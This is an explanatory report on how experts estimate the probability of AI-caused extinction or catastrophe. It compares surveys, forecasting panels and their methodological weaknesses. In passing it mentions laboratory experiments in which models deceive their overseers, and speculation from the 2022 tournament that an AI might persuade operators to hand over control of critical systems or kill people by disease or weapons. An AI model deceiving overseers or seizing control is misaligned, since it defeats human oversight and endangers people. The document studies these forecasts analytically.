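# The evidence and models behind expert forecasts of AI catastrophe

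## What the forecasts claim and what could support them

Forecasts of AI catastrophe estimate the probability that artificial intelligence will kill everyone or permanently deprive humanity of control over its future. Researchers, company staff and professional forecasters publish these estimates, often informally called p(doom), and they range from well under 1% to near certainty. Most forecasters give a number and some reasons, but no calculation that derives the number from the reasons.

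These numbers reached a general audience in September 2026. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, resigned and accused Anthropic and its rival OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research, publicly agreed with him the next day. Alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their designers intend. Hubinger put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" within the next decade at more than 10%, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, and said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI that outthinks the cleverest people. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* noted that this was his personal view, not a company estimate. He also called the risk from present chatbots low.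 In a follow-up quoted in IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026), he said he worried about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors.

The BBC's Newsnight put the figure to Geoffrey Hinton, who won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on machine learning. He answered that nobody knows how to estimate such a risk, and that 10% nevertheless seemed "not an unreasonable estimate", according to NDTV Profit's *'10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable'* (2026). He also thought it "very foolish" to assume a risk as low as 1%, a remark that appears in NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?*

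Critics asked where the number came from. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said it was "not grounded on science" (Scribner, 2026, *Enough predictions*). Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, called it "a hunch with a percent sign" that drew its authority from the speaker's reputation. She drew on *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They republished it that autumn because they thought the newer estimates were no more rigorous than the old ones.

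Hinton replied in an interview with *The Guardian*, according to 凤凰网's *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026), a Chinese news report. He said he was not predicting anything, only conveying that something extremely serious had a real chance of happening, and that nobody would get into a car that had a 10% chance of overturning. He gives up the precision of the 10% but not its rough size. Every day, people get into cars that have a one-in-a-million chance of overturning. Hinton, who had already ruled out 1%, needs some reason to think that the risk from AI is closer to 10% than to one in a million.

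Huang's forecast also needs support. He has put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2030 at 0%, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *What did Jensen Huang say about AI ending the world by 2030?* Taken literally, that is a much stronger claim than Hinton's, because under the ordinary rules for updating a probability, no later evidence can raise it from exactly zero. Hinton said on CNN that Huang's confidence was misplaced because nobody can accurately calculate the risks of a technology that has never existed before, as Geo News reported in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang slams 'AI godfather'* (2026). The same argument counts against a confident estimate of 10%.

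### Outcomes, dates and conditions

Some of this quarrel was not a disagreement, because the people in it were forecasting different things.

Extinction is the death of every human being. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of humanity's power over its future, so the term also covers a world in which billions of people live under AI systems they can never again overrule. Because every extinction is an existential catastrophe, a forecaster cannot coherently give extinction a higher probability than existential catastrophe over the same period. Forecasting studies have defined a global catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. Such a catastrophe need not be existential. For example, an engineered virus could kill 15% of humanity and leave survivors who rebuild. Humanity could also irreversibly lose control to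 AI systems without anyone dying, which would be an existential catastrophe but not a global one under this definition.

The term p(doom) does not consistently refer to any one of these outcomes. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) explains that some people use it to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of control over society. Even careful writers mix these meanings. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) uses both "existential catastrophes" and "extinction" for a single figure of 25%. Hinton confirmed on Newsnight that his estimate referred to the killing of all humans, but two weeks later an interviewer presented it to Huang as the chance of societal collapse.

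IBTimes Australia lined up several of the best-known figures and described them as different numbers on the same claim. Set out with their terms, they look like this (Dario Amodei is Anthropic's chief executive, and Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that has long warned of extinction):

| Forecaster | Figure | Outcome | Period or condition | Source |
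|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger | more than 10% | AI kills all humans | next decade | CBS News |
| Hinton, September | 10% "not unreasonable" | AI kills all humans | next decade | NDTV Profit |
| Hinton, October | 10–20% | human extinction | coming decades | 凤凰网 |
| Amodei | 10–25% | civilisational catastrophe | no date given | IBTimes Australia |
| Yudkowsky | near certainty | everyone dies | if companies build superhuman AI with present methods | IBTimes Australia |
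| Huang | 0% | human extinction | by 2030 | Attack of the Fanboy |

Shendruk quotes Hubinger's "within the next decade" correctly but then describes his figure as the chance that AI will destroy humanity by 2030, which makes him sound far more alarmed than he was. How much this matters depends on how the risk is spread over the years. As an illustration, if the annual chance h is constant and the ten-year total is exactly 10%, then 1 − (1 − h)^10 = 0.10, so h is about 1.05% and the chance of extinction between Hubinger's post and the end of 2030 is roughly 4.4%. If most of the danger comes later, from systems that do not exist yet, the figure for 2030 could be much smaller. Hubinger and Huang would still disagree, but the gap between them would be smaller than "10% against 0%".

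Conditions make even more difference. Yudkowsky's near certainty applies to a world in which someone builds superhuman AI with present methods. To compare it with Hubinger's figure, one has to multiply:

P(extinction by a date) = P(superhuman AI by that date) × P(extinction by that date, given superhuman AI)

One way to estimate p(doom) over the next ten years is to multiply the chance that superhuman AI arrives in that time by the chance that, if it does, it kills everyone within the same period. This leaves out routes to extinction that don't require superhuman AI. Someone who puts the first chance at 12% and the second at 95% gets about 11%, as does someone who puts them at 90% and 12%. They would report the same p(doom) but want quite different things done about it.

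Forecasters also have to assume something about how people will respond to the danger, and they rarely say what. A reader commenting on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that an asteroid forecaster can leave out any attempt to deflect the asteroid, and a climate forecaster can assume that nobody cuts emissions. AI has no such baseline, because companies work on making their systems controllable as an ordinary part of building a product that customers want. A forecaster can still state which policies and safeguards a probability assumes, so the commenter's conclusion that probabilities are useless for AI seems too strong. But a figure without that statement is hard to use.

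### What a subjective probability is

All the numbers in the table are subjective probabilities. A subjective probability measures how confident a person is in a claim, given what that person knows. The 50% chance of heads on a coin, by contrast, describes what happens over many tosses, and anyone with a coin can check it. The rules of probability require only that a person's subjective figures be consistent with one another. Someone who gives extinction 10% must give survival 90%, and cannot give existential catastrophe, which includes extinction, only 5%.

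Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* mainly argues that a number that only has to agree with the speaker's other numbers can never turn out to be wrong about the world, and so carries no information about it. If someone puts the chance of catastrophe at 30% and humanity survives, the forecast isn't refuted, because it gave survival a 70% chance. Narayanan and Kapoor largely accept that a person can assign a probability to a unique event. They object that these particular estimates are unreliable and lack justification, which better evidence could in principle change. Their objection is sounder. A single result can't refute a 30% forecast for an election either, but people still find such forecasts useful because the same forecaster has called many other elections.

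Superforecasters are people selected for their measured accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitical questions. The name comes from Philip Tetlock's research on forecasting. When a superforecaster gives a ceasefire a 17% chance, the number is informative because roughly 17% of the other events to which that person gave a 17% chance have happened. Domain experts are chosen for their knowledge of a subject, such as AI, regardless of their forecasting record. The two groups' forecasts can differ widely. In a 2022 tournament, the median forecast of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters.

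A single percentage also doesn't show how much evidence lies behind it. Lohn, who writes for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, explains this with a six-sided die of which you have seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. A third of the sides you have seen have a star, so 1/3 is a fair estimate of the chance of rolling one. But you can be sure of only one star, so your evidence supports a probability of 1/6, and up to 4/6 remains possible because the three unseen sides might all have stars. The gap between 1/6 and 4/6 comes from not knowing what is on half the die, in addition to the randomness of the roll.

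Lohn proposes recording an expert's view as three numbers that add up to one: certainty that the catastrophe will happen, certainty that it will not, and ignorance. For the die these are 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6, and dividing the first by the sum of the first two gives the 1/3. For an expert who says 25%, the three numbers might be 0.25, 0.75 and 0, which describes someone who thinks the evidence is complete and mostly reassuring. They might also be 0.001, 0.003 and 0.996, which describes someone who knows almost nothing and cannot rule anything out. Hinton's remarks on Newsnight sound much like the second case. The three numbers add no evidence and are as subjective as the single percentage, but they would at least keep a listener from mistaking a guess for a measurement. Lohn warns that an analyst who has only the percentage cannot recover them.

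### Three ways to justify a probability

Narayanan and Kapoor hold that a forecaster asked why the number is 10% and not 0.1% has only three known ways to answer. The forecaster can point to past frequencies, a trusted model, or personal judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor call these inductive, deductive and subjective estimation.

Car insurance is the standard example of estimating risk from past frequencies. An insurer looks at past accidents among similar drivers, such as those of the same age, in the same city or with the same type of car. This group of past cases is called the reference class. Choosing it always involves some judgement, but for car accidents this does little harm. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that the estimate might vary by around 20% between datasets, which an insurer can tolerate. The estimate becomes less reliable the less the event resembles past ones, and they think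 extinction by AI is so unlike past events that no reference class can provide a number.

Researchers can estimate the probability of something nobody has ever observed if they have a model they trust. Asteroid impact is the only existential risk for which Narayanan and Kapoor accept a calculated probability. Astronomers have recorded thousands of small impacts. The frequency of impacts falls as their energy rises, so researchers can fit that relationship and extend it to impacts larger than any in the record. They then use data from nuclear weapons tests and some assumptions from physics to estimate how much energy would throw up enough dust to darken the skies and ruin agriculture worldwide. Combining the two gives an estimate of how often such an impact should occur. This works because the system is purely physical, whereas the unknowns for AI are technological progress and how people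 govern it. Researchers have tried to estimate how much computation human-level AI would need by assuming that it matches the human brain, but Narayanan and Kapoor find those assumptions far shakier than the asteroid ones, and the estimates don't address whether anyone would lose control of the resulting AI.

The remaining basis for a forecast is judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster who relies on judgement still needs frequencies or a model, and only avoids explaining which of them the number came from. They are partly right, but a forecaster may also know of experiments in which models deceive their overseers, past technologies that went wrong, and theoretical arguments on both sides. This evidence can reasonably change a probability estimate even though it doesn't produce one, but there is no established way to decide by how much. The Cosmos Institute essay contrasts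 this with COVID-19, where researchers put data on hospital admissions into epidemiological models that they could test against actual deaths. No tested model connects the rate at which an AI system deceives people in a laboratory to the chance that its successors kill everyone, so two sensible people can read the same experiment and change their estimates by very different amounts.

In practice the three also mix. A forecaster can divide the path to catastrophe into steps and multiply their probabilities, which looks like a model, but still estimate every one of those probabilities by judgement.

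Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is about using such forecasts in public policy, and they don't object to them as an academic exercise. They argue that a government that restricts what people may do, for example by limiting the open release of AI models, owes those people a justification they could accept, and that a guess is not enough. They put the burden of proof on whoever wants the restriction, so they decline to examine whether forecasters might be underestimating the risk. That rule may be fair for legislators, but it doesn't help estimate the risk, because an estimate of 0.01% needs support just as an estimate of 10% does.

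### Whether experts know better

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that forecasters of AI catastrophe have no special knowledge, evidence or models that would make their hunches more credible than anyone else's. This conclusion combines several claims, and some could be true while others are false.

Some experts may hold evidence that others lack. Hubinger works at Anthropic, which trains some of the most capable models. When he wrote that self-improvement was happening faster than expected, he was referring to something Anthropic had already announced, but outsiders can only partly check such an announcement. An expert with private evidence might be right to give a higher or lower number than the public record supports, but be unable to show why.

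A quantitative model is the easiest of the three to check for, because a forecaster who has one can publish it. Narayanan and Kapoor read the reasons that participants gave in the 2022 tournament and found mostly speculation that anyone might engage in, such as that an AI might persuade the operators of critical systems to hand over control, or might cool the planet because computers run faster in the cold. Hubinger gave reasons for worry but no calculation in the posts that the press quoted.

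Even without private evidence or a model, AI experts could judge the shared evidence better than laypeople do. A radiologist and a patient can look at the same scan, and the radiologist's opinion is worth more. She has no secret information and may use no formula, but she has seen thousands of scans and later found out which of her readings were wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor partly concede that such judgement matters. They write that if anyone is to rely on these forecasts at all, it should be on the superforecasters' rather than the AI experts', because past research found that trained forecasters do better than domain experts. That preference only makes sense if some people judge thin evidence better than others do. They respond that skill at predicting elections may not carry over to predicting extinction. But researchers can measure how far forecasting skill carries over from one kind of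 question to another, at least on questions whose answers are already known.

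## Surveys and panels of experts and the public

Surveys can show whether a prominent individual forecast, such as Hubinger's 10%, is similar to what other people in the field would give. Several organisations have asked large groups about AI catastrophe, and the median answers range from less than 0.1% to 70%. Much of that range comes from differences in the question, the answer format and who chose to reply.

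### The AI Impacts surveys

The longest series of surveys comes from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California. Katja Grace led its surveys in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) describes the 2016 survey, which drew replies from 352 researchers who had published at one of two leading machine-learning conferences. Grace, Stewart and colleagues reported the 2023 survey in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). It went to authors from six venues, and 2,778 replied.

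In the most quoted question, the team asked how likely future AI advances are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". This is close to the definition of existential catastrophe, and it sets no date. In 2023, 1,321 researchers answered this version, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is higher because a few large answers pull it up. For example, if four people say 2% and one says 70%, the median is 2% and the mean is 15.6%. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, found that the middle 90% of the 2023 answers ranged from 0% to 70%. Because the answers vary so widely, "researchers think the risk is 5%" is a poor summary of them.

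Other researchers, chosen at random, saw one of two narrower versions. One covered only catastrophes caused by human inability to control advanced AI, and the other covered only the next 100 years. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods gives medians of 5% or 10% for all three versions. Each narrower version covers only some of the outcomes in the general version, so it can't be more probable. Yet one of them got a median of 10% when the general version got 5%. Different people answered each version, so no individual contradicted themselves, but randomly chosen groups should hold similar views. The similarity of the answers supports AI Impacts' claim that the typical researcher gives at least 5%, but it doesn't show that researchers had a definite estimate in mind before they were asked.

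Grace's team ran the latest survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, the team wrote to 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 replies and analysed 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. The median answer to the general version was 10% and the mean was 18.3%. Across all three versions, 51% of researchers gave at least 10% and 26% gave at least 25%.

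The commentator Richard Hanania gives the quartiles of the same survey as 1%, 10% and 25%, meaning that a quarter of researchers answered 1% or less and a quarter answered 25% or more. Portfolio's percentages are consistent with the 10% and 25% figures, but Hanania's post is the only source for the 1%.

Researchers probably became somewhat more worried, but not twice as worried, even though the median doubled in a year. The mean rose by only about two points. If most people answer in round numbers such as 5% and 10%, as seems likely, the median can't move gradually from one to the other. It jumps when the share of people giving at least 10% passes one half. According to Grace and colleagues, that share was already between 37.8% and 51.4% in 2023, depending on the wording.

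Changing the wording of a timing question can move the answers by decades. These surveys define high-level machine intelligence as machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In the December 2024 survey, researchers gave it a 50% chance of arriving by 2042, but when asked about the automation of every occupation, they gave 2098 as the 50% year. The 56-year gap is hard to explain, because occupations are made of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Portfolio reports that the survey team isn't sure of the reason. The gap goes back to 2016, when researchers expected high-level machine intelligence in 45 years and full automation of labour in 122.

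*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a survey of 296 researchers who had presented at the two conferences that AI Impacts used for its 2016 survey. Their median probability that human-level machine intelligence would turn out "extremely bad", with human extinction as the example, was 2%. The figure was 5% on a comparable question in the 2016 survey.

Someone can assign a substantial probability to catastrophe and still be optimistic overall. In 2023, 68% of researchers thought good outcomes from high-level machine intelligence were more likely than bad ones, and 48% of those optimists gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. In the December 2024 survey, 83% thought that AI making false information easier to spread deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years, while 46% thought the same of a powerful AI with badly set goals. Portfolio cites a survey of more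 than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern in answer to an open-ended question. These results are compatible, because someone who thinks extinction is 5% likely and disinformation is nearly certain can spend more time worrying about disinformation.

### Slow and rapid progress in the LEAP panel

The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 tournament, now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), repeatedly collecting forecasts from AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In the ninth wave, between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the institute asked them for the probability that AI will cause a global catastrophe, again defined as the death of over a tenth of humanity within five years.

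It asked for this probability under two assumptions about AI in 2030. In the slow scenario AI is a capable assistant to human workers, and in the rapid scenario it matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports these medians for the experts:

| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
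| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The increase in risk is roughly fivefold for 2050 and 2100, as the Institute summarises it, but more than twelvefold for 2030. In their written reasons, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress is more dangerous because society has less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt governments to act before one killed a tenth of humanity.

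The estimates in both columns are conditional on a scenario, so an overall forecast also requires the probability of each scenario. Someone who gives rapid progress a 25% chance, and treats every other case as being as dangerous as the slow one, would put the risk by 2100 at 0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 2% = 4%. Much of the disagreement about catastrophe could therefore come from disagreement about the speed of progress.

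LEAP's 10% for rapid progress also doesn't indicate agreement with the 10% from AI Impacts, because LEAP asked about a global catastrophe and AI Impacts asked about something close to an existential one. Neither figure can be converted into the other without separate figures for extinction and for a loss of power in which nobody dies. AI Impacts acknowledges it doesn't know how much of its respondents' probability is for literal extinction, and some respondents' written comments suggest the share is low.

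The ninth wave also included a question about a much smaller disaster, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median expert put the probability at 62%, the median superforecaster at 70% and the median member of the public at 35%. Superforecasters were more worried than experts here, although in the 2022 tournament they had been far less worried than AI experts about extinction. They may find it easy to imagine an accident but very hard to imagine one leading to the end of humanity.

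### A broader definition of catastrophe

MIT FutureTech and the MIT AI Risk Initiative published a study in June 2026 with far higher estimates for a much nearer date. They used the Delphi method, in which experts rate risks anonymously, read one another's reasoning and revise their ratings. Their panel of 272 experts from 37 countries went through three rounds in late 2025. The panel judged 18 of 24 categories of AI risk more than 10% likely to cause catastrophic harm by 2030, according to the trade publication IDM.

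By contrast, the median LEAP expert gave a global catastrophe by 2030 only a 1% chance, even with rapid AI progress. But LEAP's threshold for a catastrophe is over 800 million deaths, while the MIT panel's was more than one million. The MIT panel also counted losses of more than $100 billion, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy, even without any deaths. Because any one of these outcomes was enough, a catastrophe by the panel's definition had to be at least as probable as the most likely of them.

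The financial threshold of $100 billion is low enough for ordinary crime to reach. The Forecasting Research Institute quotes an FBI figure of nearly $21 billion in cybercrime losses for 2025. Five such years would exceed $100 billion, counting only losses reported to one country's police. AI didn't cause most of those losses, though, and the MIT panel may not have had a slow accumulation of fraud in mind.

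The panel's categories are also broad. When it assumed that people would adopt cost-effective safeguards, five risks stayed above 10%, including environmental harm and the combined category of inequality and unemployment. The percentages for the 24 risks can't be added to get a total because the risks overlap, and 18 risks of at least 10% each would sum to at least 180%.

Ordered by how bad the outcome has to be, the experts' answers look like this:

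| Outcome | By when | Experts' answer | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction or similar disempowerment | no date | median 5% (2023), 10% (2024) | Grace and colleagues; Portfolio |
| AI-related death of more than 10% of humanity within five years | 2100 | median 2% if slow, 10% if rapid | Forecasting Research Institute |
| Over one million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy | 2030 | above 10% for 18 of 24 risks | IDM |
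| At least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | 2050 | median 62% | Forecasting Research Institute |

A headline about experts fearing an AI "catastrophe" could refer to any row of the table. IDM's report put the MIT result next to the 3% for extinction from the 2022 tournament, and a reader could easily conclude that experts had become far more frightened since 2022.

### The public

Polls of the public often express likelihood in words instead of numbers. In October 2025, YouGov asked 1,770 American adults how likely AI was to destroy humanity, and 53% answered "somewhat" or "very" likely. The blog essay *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (SmarterArticles, 2026) describes this as a clear majority calmly agreeing that humanity may not survive.

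It's unclear what probability people mean by "somewhat likely". The destruction of humanity would kill more than 50 people, so it can't be more likely than LEAP's small disaster over the same period. Yet the median member of the public in LEAP gave that disaster only a 35% chance by 2050. This suggests that many people call something "somewhat likely" when they think it will probably not happen. The comparison is inexact, because the two samples were different and the YouGov question, as the essay reports it, had no date.

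Whether the public is more worried than the experts depends on the question. Members of the public in LEAP thought a deadly accident much less likely than the experts did. But in a 2025 Pew survey that Portfolio cites, only 17% of American adults expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years, compared with 56% of AI experts.

### Percentages and odds

The answer format can affect a survey's result far more than who answers. Alongside the 2022 tournament, Karger and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute tested this on members of the public. When people gave the probability of human extinction from any cause as a percentage, the median was 5%. Another group first saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from a lightning strike, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their median was about 1 in 15 million, or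 750,000 times lower.

The lower number is not a reliable measure of the public's opinion either. If the risk were 1 in 15 million every century, humanity could expect to last more than a billion years, which seems absurdly optimistic for a species with nuclear weapons. A percentage scale encourages answers between 1 and 100, which pushes very small probabilities up, while an example containing the number 300,000 encourages large numbers after the "1 in", which pushes them down. Because the format and the examples changed together, the result doesn't show which of them caused the difference. It does show that many people had no stable number in mind before the researchers asked.

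In the experiment, ordinary members of the public estimated the risk of extinction from any cause, so the results can't be used directly to correct the AI Impacts figures. AI Impacts gives several reasons for thinking that AI researchers are less affected. A researcher who believes the risk is 0.0001% and feels obliged to give a whole number would presumably write 0% or 1%, not 5%. Many researchers gave 10% or 50%, and it would be odd if they all meant a tiny probability. AI Impacts knows of only one experiment that found the effect, and nobody has established that the odds format gives more accurate answers. If more thought led people to much lower numbers, researchers who had thought a lot about the effects of smarter-than-human machines should give lower answers than the rest, but they give similar or slightly higher ones.

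The argument about whole numbers depends on the researcher already having a tiny number in mind and rounding it. Someone with a vague sense that catastrophe is "unlikely but possible" could well choose 5% when asked for a percentage, but might have chosen 1 in 10,000 if asked for odds. The comparison with researchers who have thought more about the subject is better evidence, although they too answered in percentages. AI Impacts already assigns its question wordings at random, so it could test whether the format changes the answers by asking some respondents for odds.

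### Who answers

The response rate of the AI Impacts surveys fell from 21% in 2016 to 15% in 2023 and 10% in December 2024. The latest rate isn't unusual for a survey of this size. AI Impacts cites an analysis of 199 surveys that found a median response rate of 26%, but an expected rate of around 10% for surveys with more than 20,000 invitations. A low response rate distorts the result only if the people who reply have different views from those who don't.

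Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the 2023 survey's questions and declined to answer because many of them took "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", he told Scientific American (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*). He objected in particular to questions that told respondents to assume high-level machine intelligence. The general extinction question doesn't include that assumption, so this objection doesn't apply to the 5% figure. But if many researchers decline because they dismiss the whole subject, the survey will overstate how worried the field is.

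AI Impacts tries to prevent this by paying respondents, and its 2023 invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". About 95% of those who answered anything reached the end of the survey, so very few can have quit on seeing the extinction questions. About 15% of the people who look at the questions answer none of them, but extinction doesn't come up until the third page. In 2024 AI Impacts invited non-respondents to say why they had declined. Only 12 did, and two of them wanted to prevent consequences they expected from this kind of research.

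Suppose researchers who put the risk of catastrophe at 10% or more were twice as likely to reply to the survey as everyone else. If x is their true share of the field, their share of respondents is 2x / (2x + 1 − x), and setting this equal to the reported 51% gives x ≈ 34%. Selection bias could therefore mean that fewer than half of researchers hold this view, but the bias would have to be extreme for them to be a small minority.

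Staff at the companies that build the most advanced systems are likely to be underrepresented for a different reason, as Portfolio notes. AI Impacts finds researchers through their publications, and these companies publish less and less. Their staff are the most likely to have private evidence, but it isn't obvious whether including more of them would raise or lower the median.

Selection is a bigger problem for smaller panels, because their organisers have to seek out experts. The 2022 tournament's organisers recruited some experts through the effective altruism movement, whose members try to do the most good they can and often treat AI catastrophe as one of the most pressing problems. People from those networks know the arguments well, but many joined because they found the arguments convincing. AI Impacts has less of this problem. It accepts that AI safety researchers are probably more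 likely than others to reply, but only 10.3% of its 2023 respondents said they were particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines.

Self-selection can greatly skew survey results, as an audience at Harvard shows. On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke there about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, moderated the event and put counterarguments to Soares. About 180 people came, and 89 of them answered a survey both before and after the event. Kestin and Soares (2026) reported in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* that these respondents' median estimate of existential risk from AI rose from 50% to 70%.

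The audience's median of 50% before the talk is ten times the median of the AI researchers in 2023. People who spend an evening on a book with that title are hardly typical, but Kestin and Soares also changed the question. They told the audience to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention", which rules out much of what might prevent a catastrophe. They also replaced the blank for a number with seven ranges, the lowest of which was "under 5%". The median before the talk fell in the middle range, 40–60%, and anyone who had no idea and ticked that box also counted as 50%.

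The median's rise to 70% also makes the shift look larger than it was, because the median moved up by only one box and the mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Newcomers moved most, with nine of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject raising their estimates and none lowering them. Two of the ten self-described experts lowered their estimates and none raised them, but that is too few people to show that experts resist the argument. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that people who have just heard a speaker argue for a high number may feel some pressure to report one.

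News events may have similar effects on researchers. Between 1 and 9 October 2026, a month after Coxon's resignation, the news site Cybernews surveyed 103 people who had published or contributed to AI papers. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that nearly 40% wanted to slow the development of the most advanced systems, and 30.4% found it "very plausible" that a self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. In November, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping such work. This may be the same survey, with the higher figure including those who wanted a complete stop.

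This result is hard to compare with December 2024, when 34% of the AI Impacts respondents preferred slower progress. The questions differed, and even a perfectly random sample of 103 people has a margin of error of about nine points either way. Calling a major risk plausible is also very different from giving a probability of extinction.

### Agreement without independent evidence

AI Impacts defends its surveys mainly as evidence against the claim, which people used to make, that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction. It doesn't claim that its numbers are reliable forecasts. The surveys do seem to refute that claim about researchers. Even with generous allowances for selection bias and question wording, a large minority of them put the risk higher than anyone would accept from a power station.

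It's unclear whether the average of researchers' answers should be close to the truth. When many people guess the number of beans in a jar, some guess too high and others too low, and the errors largely cancel. The errors don't cancel if everyone has read the same wrong number on the label. Researchers who have read the same essays and published estimates may share the same errors, and surveying more researchers like them won't remove those errors.

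Kauk put the general AI Impacts question to 241 AI language models in November 2026. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower range than among human researchers. Of the models' explanations, 18% mentioned surveys, forecasters, researchers or other experts. Kauk concludes that the answers are unlikely to be independent judgements and plausibly reflect an average of what humans have written. They should therefore not be counted as 241 further opinions. Human researchers clearly don't copy one another to that extent, since their answers run from 0% to 100%, but a survey that collects only the number doesn't show whether a researcher worked it out or remembered it from elsewhere.

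One result from AI Impacts' 2023 survey suggests that thinking about the question beforehand made little difference to researchers' answers. Those who had given the social effects of smarter-than-human machines "a little" or "very little" thought, including some who couldn't remember thinking about them at all, had a median of 5%, the same as all respondents. AI Impacts reasonably uses this to show that worried enthusiasts didn't produce the headline figure. But the result is also hard to reconcile with the idea that the 5% comes from expert analysis.

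## Structured debates and the reasons forecasters give

The Forecasting Research Institute has run two projects that asked participants for numerical forecasts and the reasons behind them, gave them weeks or months to debate, and then measured how much their forecasts had changed. In both projects, the participants most and least worried about AI disagreed almost as much at the end as at the start.

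### The 2022 tournament

The institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. According to *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, 89 were superforecasters, which leaves 80 experts on AI and other threats to humanity. Some accounts swap the two numbers, including the summary of the AI results that Hadshar wrote with the institute, although that summary's table counts forecasts from 88 superforecasters.

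An ordinary forecasting tournament pays people for accuracy once the outcomes are known. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) argued that this works poorly for existential risk because feedback on accuracy comes so slowly. It is also impossible to reward someone for correctly predicting extinction after it happens. For dates after 2030, the organisers therefore used reciprocal scoring. Participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and the closest predictions scored highest. The institute also offered money for persuading others, and paid bonuses to people who both wrote persuasive reasons and predicted other people's forecasts well.

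Participants went through four stages, revising their forecasts and written reasons in teams, and each team summarised the arguments its members had made. Hadshar gives these medians for AI:

| Outcome caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of humanity dies within five years | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
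| Extinction, or fewer than 5,000 survivors | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The 3% is the median of only 29 AI experts. For extinction from any cause by 2100, the medians were 6% for experts and 1% for superforecasters. People sometimes quote these as the figures for AI alone. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, did so in a podcast interview (Rodriguez and Harris, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, 2024).

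Much of the teams' argument was about whether an advanced AI would have any practical way to kill everyone. Doubters pointed out that millions of people live in very remote places, and argued that an AI would have little reason to make the great effort needed to kill them. Others listed engineered diseases, nuclear weapons and attacks on supply chains as possible methods, and argued that an AI might need to succeed only once.

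The point about remote survivors explains only a small part of the gap between the two groups' extinction forecasts. The groups disagreed mostly about whether AI would kill a tenth of humanity in the first place. Dividing a group's extinction figure by its catastrophe figure gives a rough chance that an AI catastrophe, if one happens, ends in extinction. That chance is 25% for the AI experts and 18% for the superforecasters, whereas the experts' figure for a catastrophe of any kind is 5.6 times the superforecasters'.

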